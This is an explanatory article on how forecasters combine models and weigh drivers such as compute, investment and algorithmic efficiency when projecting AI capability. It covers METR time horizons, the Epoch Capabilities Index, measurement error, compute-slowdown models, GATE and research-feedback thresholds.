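# Combining models and weighing drivers in forecasts of AI capability progress

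## What forecasters combine and why one model is not enough

Forecasts of AI progress estimate how capable AI systems will be at a future date, or when they will reach a stated level of ability. Most quantitative forecasts fit a mathematical model to past values of a numerical measure of capability, then extend the model into the future. Several models usually fit the past data about equally well, but their predictions diverge soon after the data end. Spending on AI, the power of computer chips and the efficiency of training methods have also all grown together over the last decade, so it is hard to tell from the data which of these caused the progress. Statisticians address the first problem by averaging models instead of picking one, and the second by weighing candidate causes according to how well the data support each. AI forecasters have adopted some of these methods but have hardly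 tried others.

### Two measures of capability

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, is poorly suited to measuring AI progress over long periods because AI systems often go from very low scores to near-perfect ones within a few years. Two measures avoid this problem.

The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured as the time a skilled human needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the measure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The AI system attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to estimate the system's chance of success at each length. The 50% horizon is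 the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. About all anyone can say of the latest reading, then, is that it is at least 16 hours. That number describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI runs. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do, and the human in the comparison is more like a new hire than someone who knows the project.

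The second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per AI system that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates from many benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the equation behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak systems from strong ones. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a system at 140 should score 25% and a system at 150 should score 72%. If the slope were 0.08 and the difficulty the same, the two systems should score 39% and 59%. Because different systems share some benchmarks, Epoch can solve for all the C, D and α values at once and compare systems that were never tested on the same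 benchmark.

The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166. Two newer systems, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since scored highest on the index, though Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

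The two measures move together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which laid the groundwork for the ECI, fitted a straight line from capability score to the logarithm of the time horizon and reported an R² of 0.85, meaning that the score accounted for 85% of the variation. When the index launched, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that ratio still holds, the recent pace of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months.

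### Drivers and the arithmetic that links them

A driver is an input that plausibly causes capability progress. The usual list has training compute (the quantity of calculation that goes into training a system), data, algorithmic efficiency and investment. Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Two identities tie most of these together:

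compute = spending × compute per dollar

effective compute = compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that investment grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and compute per dollar by about 1.5. At those rates, a developer who spends $100 million on compute this year would spend $250 million next year and get 3.75 times as much physical compute. This is close to the roughly fourfold annual growth the paper cites for the largest training runs. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, effective compute rises 11.25 times, which the paper rounds down to ten.

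The factor of three is the soft spot. The same authors cite a newer estimate, from Ho and colleagues, of about six.

| Growth | Lower algorithmic estimate | Higher algorithmic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, per year | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Compute per dollar, per year | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| Physical compute, per year | 3.75× | 3.75× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | 3× | 6× |
| Effective compute, per year | 11.25× | 22.5× |
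| Effective compute, after three years | about 1,400× | about 11,400× |

A disagreement by a factor of two about one driver has become a factor of eight in three years.

These identities hold by definition and don't describe capability, so a forecaster still needs a rule for converting effective compute into time horizons or ECI points. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that exponential growth in effective compute might produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between. The identities also have no separate term for data. When better data lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute, the gain is counted as algorithmic efficiency.

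### Trend models and structural models

A trend model extrapolates capability against calendar time without modeling its causes. Ho and colleagues, for example, found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (the ECI is a rescaled version). They extended the line three years to October 2028 and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive, partly because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

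A structural model derives capability from drivers and the relations between them, so forecasters can use it to address questions that a trend model can't, such as what happens if investment stops growing. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of ECI points. To match 14 points a year, that number has to be 13.3 if algorithmic efficiency triples annually and 10.4 if it grows sixfold. Both versions reproduce the recent past exactly. But if spending stops growing while hardware and algorithms improve as before, the first version predicts 8.7 points a year and the second 9.9. The trend model still predicts 14 because it doesn't include spending.

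That flexibility adds sources of error, because each driver's growth rate is uncertain and the assumed relations between drivers may be wrong. For example, algorithms might not keep improving at the old pace if nobody bought more compute to test them on. The fixed rate for converting effective compute into ECI points is also doubtful. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and 14 a year among reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. If effective compute grew steadily through the shift to reasoning models, as the ten-year averages suggest, no single conversion rate fits both periods. Structural models can also include feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Growth may then become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises and doubling times shorten.

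### Three kinds of uncertainty

Epoch AI, for example, forecast its own index by drawing a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that led the index when they were released, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line reaches 170 when extended to 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.4.

Some of that spread is noise in the data. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, but the 90% interval around its score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress at the current pace. Releases also scatter around any trend line. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above this one and Gemini 3 Pro a point below. Time horizon estimates also shifted when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks, though most stayed within their earlier confidence intervals.

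Then there are the parameters. Even if the frontier truly follows a straight line, 13 noisy points do not fix its slope and starting level exactly. Epoch handles this by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores. Each refit d gives an intercept a, a slope b and a typical scatter s. The forecast probability that the next frontier model at date t scores below x is the average over all the refits:

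P(score < x at date t) = (1/500) × Σ F_d((x − a_d − b_d·t) / s_d)

where F_d is the Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails for small samples. Errors in slope matter more the further out the forecast goes, so the interval widens from 8.0 points in June 2026 to 10.1 in January 2027. More data would narrow it.

All 500 refits are straight lines, however, so Epoch's interval leaves out the third kind of uncertainty, which is whether a straight line is the right model at all. Epoch's older trend line for non-reasoning models shows that this omission can lead to large errors. In mid-December 2024 that line stood at about 134, with a 90% interval from 129 to 139. OpenAI released o1 that week, and it scored 142.7. Even the bottom of o1's own interval, 140.9, was above the top of the trend's interval. Epoch drew the older line in hindsight and excluded reasoning models from it, so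 this was not a published forecast that failed, but a forecaster who relied on the old trend would have made the same error. Handling score noise or slopes more carefully would not have helped, because the error came from assuming that one slope would continue.

Forecasters who use two lines can still disagree about when the pace changed and by how much. A separate Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and put the acceleration at 90%. The analysis that found a rise from 6 points a year to 14, an acceleration of over 130%, ties it to the first reasoning models in September 2024. The newer line implied a score of about 165 for early September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released then, scored 166. But a curve that bent gently upwards would have passed near the same point, so one success three months past the last fitted release does little to separate the two. Curves fitted to METR's data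 disagree in the same way, and the gap between them becomes enormous over longer spans.

### What averaging can and cannot do

Averaging means giving each candidate model a weight, with the weights summing to one, and mixing their forecasts in those proportions. The weights may come from fit to past data, from success in predicting data held back from the fit, or from judgement. Whatever their origin, the mixture turns disagreement between models into stated uncertainty:

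total variance = average variance within models + variance between the models' central forecasts

Suppose a straight-line model predicts 170 for January 2027, with a standard deviation of 3, and a hypothetical upward-bending curve predicts 176 with the same standard deviation. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 173. The variance within each model is 9. Each central forecast lies 3 points from the average, so the between-model variance is also 9, and the combined standard deviation is the square root of 18, or about 4.2. A forecaster who used only one model would report a standard deviation of 3 and be overconfident, unless there were good grounds for ruling out the other model.

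The combined central forecast always lies between the lowest and highest candidate forecasts. If every candidate model assumes one unbroken pace, no set of weights will produce the jump of late 2024. Averaging also cannot correct an error that all the models share. Ten curves fitted to the same flawed scores will agree closely, but their agreement is little evidence that they are right. When one model predicts a plateau and another a takeoff, the midpoint may describe a future to which neither model gives much probability, so it is better to report the two predictions separately.

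The order of the work matters. The forecaster first settles which capability measure to use, which systems to include and from what date, since Epoch's slopes depend on all of these. The forecaster then chooses the candidate models, ideally writing them down before anyone has seen their predictions. Calculating weights makes sense only after both steps. Drivers need a separate step because a model can predict well even if it attributes progress to the wrong cause. In this step, the forecaster asks which drivers belong in the models and then how much each contributed. Some forecasts rest on different data or on expert opinion, and no common formula can score them, so someone has to combine them by judgement. Finally, the forecaster drops a model, moves the start date or changes a prior assumption, then reruns the forecast to see how much the answer changes.

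## Choosing the capability measure and the data

The choices a forecaster makes before fitting a model can change a forecast as much as the choice between a straight line and a curve. The forecaster must choose the capability measure, which systems to include, the start date, what success rate counts as being able to do a task, and how to handle measurement errors.

### Which measure

Different measures can put the same speed-up at different dates and sizes. Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024 on the ECI, but in METR's time horizon the acceleration is 40% and dates to October 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability metrics it checked. Even closely related indices differ, as with OpenAI's own version of the ECI, which combines public and internal tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour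 research tasks* puts its growth at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 for Epoch's index. Over two years that difference comes to 4.8 points, or about one doubling of the time horizon at the old ratio of five points per doubling.

Some measures miss most of the progress. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of its models, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to later stages of training and to reasoning models. A forecaster who extrapolated perplexity at the end of 2025 would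 have expected almost nothing, and would then have missed a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. (OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small, and a change in how the models split text into units may distort the comparison with GPT-4.)

METR has also tried measuring capability in dollars. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers, each given that amount, achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their expenditure horizons ran from $0 to $3,300, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The trial tests whether AI speeds up AI research more directly than a coding benchmark does, but six values, some of them zero, are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

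Any single index also assumes that capability is mostly one thing. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) tested this assumption on 96 model configurations scored on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid work. One common factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and it closely tracked release date. The four work benchmarks did not form their own factor. Yet when Zhu hid one of them and predicted it from the other eleven, three factors predicted it slightly better than one. This result is weak, because the advantage reversed under tree-based prediction methods and no statistical criterion had indicated three factors. It is still a reason for caution about using a general index to forecast one particular kind of work.

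### Which systems count

A trend line fitted only to record-setting systems, like Epoch's, suits a forecast of the best available system. But it is biased upward, because a system is more likely to set a record when its measurement error is positive. Suppose five systems are equally capable and each score has a standard error of 2 ECI points, about what Epoch's intervals imply. The highest of the five scores will be 2.3 points too high on average, equal to two months of progress at the recent pace. A constant bias wouldn't affect the slope, but if companies release more systems each year, the bias grows and looks like progress.

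Fitting all named releases avoids this problem but includes small, cheap models that were not meant to compete at the frontier, so the slope describes the typical product's progress.

Companies also have unreleased models. In a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The change is small compared with METR's interval, but he concedes that with only the public models, someone could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise advanced at the same pace as before.

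A time-horizon dataset can't include every release, because many releases have no measured horizon. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence up to 12 August 2026 for a hand-picked set of 62 systems. METR had measured 26 of them, all closed systems, whose developers don't release the trained model. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a horizon. Developers of closed systems often don't disclose training compute, so only seven systems had both a horizon and a compute estimate and could be used to relate the two directly.

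### The start date

METR's January 2026 table of horizons, published with its *Time Horizon 1.1* task suite, shows how much the start date matters. The doubling time is about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Growth over two years is then

growth factor = 2^(730 / doubling time in days)

The projections below all start from the 320 minutes that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 in that table, so they differ only in pace.

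| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Projected horizon | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13× | 70 hours | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48× | 254 hours | 6.3 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 295× | 1,570 hours | 39 |

The longest projection is 22 times the shortest, although all three are plain exponentials. If the doubling time instead starts at 131 days and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the resulting superexponential curve grows 212-fold in two years, 4.5 times as much as an exponential with a constant 131-day doubling time. In this example, the choice of start date affects the projection more than the choice between an exponential and a superexponential curve.

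An early start date gives more data but assumes that progress kept the same pace throughout. A late start date leaves fewer points, and most of them are recent models, which METR measures least precisely. A late start date also lets the forecaster pick the one that produces a preferred answer. It is better to choose the date for a reason outside the data, such as the arrival of reasoning models, or to treat it as unknown and average over several dates.

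Newer measurements support the faster paces. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. A secondhand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. Projecting from Opus 4.5's horizon to Astra's release in September 2026 gives about 15, 24 and 48 hours at the three paces. The 89-day pace comes closest to the reported horizon. However, METR had added longer tasks by then, and changing the tasks can by itself alter the apparent pace.

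### The success rate

METR's best-known chart uses a 50% success rate, but someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a higher one. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives the formula for converting between them:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. On the same curve, its 99% horizon is 19 seconds. That is so short partly because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

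If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon grows at the same pace as the 50% horizon and lags behind it. A tenfold gap is about 3.4 doublings, or a lag of ten months at 89 days per doubling and nearly 22 months at 196 days. A shared β is a reasonable default for this benchmark because METR found that it predicted results on held-out task families better than a separate β for each model.

### Carrying measurement error forward

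METR wrote the March note after finding a mistake in its software. A penalty term, which statisticians use to keep estimates from becoming extreme, had made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The data cover about 230 tasks in about 80 families, typically with eight attempts by each model at each task. METR then tried other defensible ways of analyzing the same data, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 changed the most.

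| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, the horizon falls when the model gets credit for more successes, because the curve can drop more steeply without failures on easy tasks. The horizon falls on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those five tasks, and METR suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

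The noise adjustment corrects for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be overestimated. METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and METR couldn't rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

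All these values lie inside METR's published confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which is 5 to 66 hours according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026). METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the analysis choices. The upper end of the interval is especially uncertain because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

The scale is also a problem because METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. Using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes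 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To test this, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both of their models scored better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy, mainly because they did better on systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result matters when choosing a start date for the trend line. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a trend line that starts in 2023 begins in the range where estimates depend most on the method. For tasks that take humans more than 30 hours, difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time they take.

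Changing the task suite can also change the measured rate of progress. Seven systems in Costa's audit had horizons on both METR's original suite and version 1.1. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that ratio, a doubling time of 120 days would become about 100 days without any change in the AI systems. Seven systems is a small sample, and Costa's regression treats the old scores as exact, but the result is reason enough not to join the two series end to end.

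These errors grow when a forecaster extends the trend. Suppose the 89-day trend runs from January 2024 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and a correction lowers only the final reading by 20%. The forecast then starts 20% lower, and the doubling time lengthens to about 93 days. Together, these changes cut the two-year projection by 37%, from 1,570 hours to about 990.

The errors are also shared across models. If METR has overestimated a task's length, that error affects the estimate for every model that attempted the task. METR's intervals come from resampling the tasks separately for each model, which is fine for describing one model but not for fitting a trend. For a forecast, it's better to draw one set of tasks and plausible task lengths, re-estimate every model on that set, refit the trend, and repeat many times. Adding more METR readings won't remove the shared errors. In Costa's audit,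 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's program, and the whole collection was about as diverse as 1.85 equally represented sources.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from ordinary work. They are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and have few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the results therefore have almost no bearing on whether AI will soon replace human workers. METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

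OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real tasks that the company's researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives rough time horizons for comparison.

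| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's agents improved at nearly the pace seen on METR's benchmark when measured at a 50% success rate, but hardly improved at 80%. The measured rate of progress can therefore depend heavily on the success rate chosen, although the 80% horizons are unreliable because they lie far below the two-hour minimum of these data.

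In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses the 80% rate to argue that influential forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. The horizons implied by ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam accepts that some gap was predictable, since a specialist might be up to ten times faster than the people METR times, but that would still leave a factor of three or four. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

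One reply is that the two measure different things. METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. Success rates rise more slowly than capability if researchers hand over harder work, and faster if they learn what agents are good at. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the increase. The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Moving a tenth of all tasks from one category to the other would change the overall rate by more than five percentage points.

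This reply weakens Naam's claim about pace more than his claim about level, because four months of data on a changing mix of tasks can't show that the gap is growing. But whatever the reason for the gap, forecasters shouldn't take their estimates of unsupervised work inside a company directly from METR's chart.

### Checks on a published data set

A reader can check most of these problems before relying on someone else's data:

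- Find the version and the download date. METR's horizons from before 3 March 2026 include the penalty error. If the series combines two versions of a benchmark, count the systems that have scores on both. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to detect a 10% stretch between METR's two suites.
- Look up where the human times came from. For 29% of METR's tasks there were too few valid human successes, so METR used an expert's estimate.
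- Plot AI difficulty against human time, as Nguyen and Fithian recommend. Where the plot is flat, a longer horizon doesn't mean much more capability.
- See which results are missing. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the September predecessor of the November report, the success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks also involved at least one human intervention, so success there did not mean working alone.
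- Read what the error bars cover. An interval from resampling tasks doesn't include errors in the task lengths or the choice of curve.
- Refit the trend with the start date a year earlier and a year later, and again without the systems near the top of the benchmark's range.

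## Drawing up the list of candidate models

After choosing the measure and the data, the forecaster has to decide which models to compare. It is safest to start with families of models that rest on different assumptions, because averaging can't correct an error that all the models share.

### Four families

One of the four families consists of trend models, or trend curves, and the other three are structural. Driver-based models forecast inputs such as compute, then convert them into capability. Compute-requirement models estimate how much effective compute a target capability needs, then forecast when developers will have that much. Two examples are Bio Anchors, which bases the requirement on the human brain, and the Direct Approach, which infers it from how well AI systems predict text. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy around such a requirement. In research-feedback models,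 AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. The AI Futures Model is one example, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes others.

| Family | What it extrapolates | Drivers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend curves | Capability against the date | None | A change of pace that lasts over several releases |
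| Driver-based | Inputs, converted into capability by a fitted rule | Compute, algorithmic efficiency, sometimes staff | Capability keeps its pace after inputs slow, or changes pace when they haven't |
| Compute-requirement | Effective compute, up to an estimated threshold | Spending, hardware, algorithms | Developers pass the threshold without the capability, or get it with far less compute |
| Research-feedback | The effect of AI on its own development | AI capability, plus compute and staff | Better AI systems don't speed up algorithmic progress, after allowing for growth in compute and staff |

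These families differ in how soon evidence can count against them. Every new AI release tests a trend curve. If a compute-requirement model puts the threshold a million times above today's largest training run, it may go untested for years unless it also predicts what happens before that threshold is reached.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would follow if compute grew more slowly. Their driver-based model starts from two equations:

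Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The horizon depends only on effective compute, through some function F. More experiments bring faster algorithmic progress, but if β is positive, each further percentage gain is harder to find.

Let g stand for a growth rate. Dividing the equation for algorithmic progress by A shows that g_A is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. If experimental compute grows steadily, g_A settles where these two terms offset each other, so that β × g_A = λ × g_E. That gives

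g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

The horizon, meanwhile, grows at

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's compute, both grow at the same rate g, and

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which in this model requires γ to be constant. The horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of compute's, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Algorithmic progress doesn't soften this effect, because it also depends on compute.

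Halving here applies to growth on a logarithmic scale. A developer that quadrupled its compute every year would double it instead, and a horizon that doubled every 7 months would double every 14. If the halving happens three years from now, a milestone five doublings away still arrives on time, because it needs only 35 months. A milestone ten doublings away would have taken 70 months at the original rate. With the halving, the first 36 months bring 5.1 doublings and the remaining 4.9 take another 68 months, so it arrives almost three years late.

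Whitfill and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their results, the 50% horizon reaches one month of work in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, where the horizon starts out shorter, the delay is seven years.

To test whether γ is constant, the researchers needed AI systems that differ in compute but not in algorithms. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's from benchmark scores. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give parallel straight lines.

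A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups, but the lines flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute at every size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each system's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same training error, the shared slope explained 94.9%. A curve with diminishing returns explained 97.2%. Under that curve, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

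The researchers call this evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. It also tests only the link from compute to the horizon, while the halving result assumes that algorithmic progress needs compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year regardless of compute, cutting annual compute growth from fourfold to twofold would slow the horizon's growth by 28%, not 50%. A version of the model that adds human researchers gives a slowdown of about 45%. No version includes AI researchers, so the model rules out, by assumption, runaway software improvement on existing hardware.

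METR's faster pace since 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days instead of 196, is harder to explain with this model. If horizon growth is a fixed multiple of compute growth, a developer that used to quadruple its compute each year must have been multiplying it by about 21 since then. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. It seems more likely that the multiple itself changed, perhaps with the arrival of reasoning models, although one company can outpace the world for a while. The model remains a good candidate for how a slowdown would spread, but its dates assume the old seven-month doubling time.

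### GATE's loop through the economy

Whitfill and colleagues' model takes the path of compute as an input, while *GATE* calculates it by modeling how AI raises economic output and how part of that output pays for more AI.

The loop starts with investment in chips and in research on hardware and software. Each year, effective compute changes as follows:

change in C = (growth of S) × C − (depreciation) × C + (new investment) × H × S

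S is software efficiency and H is the computing capacity that a dollar of new hardware buys. Better software improves every chip already installed, but better hardware only benefits new purchases. Epoch puts depreciation at around 30% a year. Expanding quickly also costs disproportionately more, since chip factories take years to build.

Some of the compute is used to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Using more compute to run a system can partly make up for using less to train it. In Epoch's example, a system trained with 10^30 operations that can use up to 100 times the usual running compute is as capable as one trained with 10^31.

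The next step converts this training-equivalent compute, X, into the share of work tasks that AI can do:

share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(X / X_start) / gap

Here f₀ is the share already automated, X_start is the level at which further automation begins, and the gap is the number of tenfold increases from there to full automation. Suppose f₀ is 10% and full automation takes 10^35 operations. A system at 10^31 can then do 28% of tasks if the gap is five, and 64% if it is ten. Two forecasters who agree on when full automation arrives can therefore disagree widely about how much is automated in the years before it.

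AI systems then work alongside people as "digital workers" on the automated tasks. Output rises less than proportionally because tasks complement one another, so the ones that only people can do become bottlenecks. Suppose AI does half of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The economy's total labor input then doubles if displaced workers can't change tasks and quadruples if they can. Finally, the economy divides its output among consumption, chips, research and other capital, and the spending on chips and research leads to further automation.

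In GATE, an imaginary planner makes these investment decisions to maximize households' long-run welfare, so the model doesn't include competition between AI companies. Epoch also acknowledges that the model leaves out data, treats all algorithmic progress as one number, and holds productivity outside AI constant. Because full automation at some level of compute is an assumption of the model, GATE can help estimate when full automation might happen but not whether it will.

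### When AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and their answer depends on three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The condition is

r × e × k > 1

where r is the response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort, e is the response of research effort to AI capability, and k is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. If the product is below one, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and growth fades unless staff or compute keeps growing.

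They estimate r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, so r is about 1. They use Epoch's data on compute and the ECI to estimate k at about 6.5, which is equivalent to 15 ECI points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The condition then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

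There is almost no direct evidence on e. As a rough check, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, and the whole product is

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not currently strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it appears to be strengthening and could soon cross the threshold. Even with a loop strength of 0.56, a lasting 1% increase in research effort from outside the loop would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%, instead of 1%.

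The result is sensitive to the inputs. Estimates of algorithmic progress now range from threefold to tenfold a year. The fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, since technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table varies these two numbers and keeps research effort tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if productivity doubled | Loop strength if productivity quadrupled |
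|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 6× | 0.46 | 0.92 |
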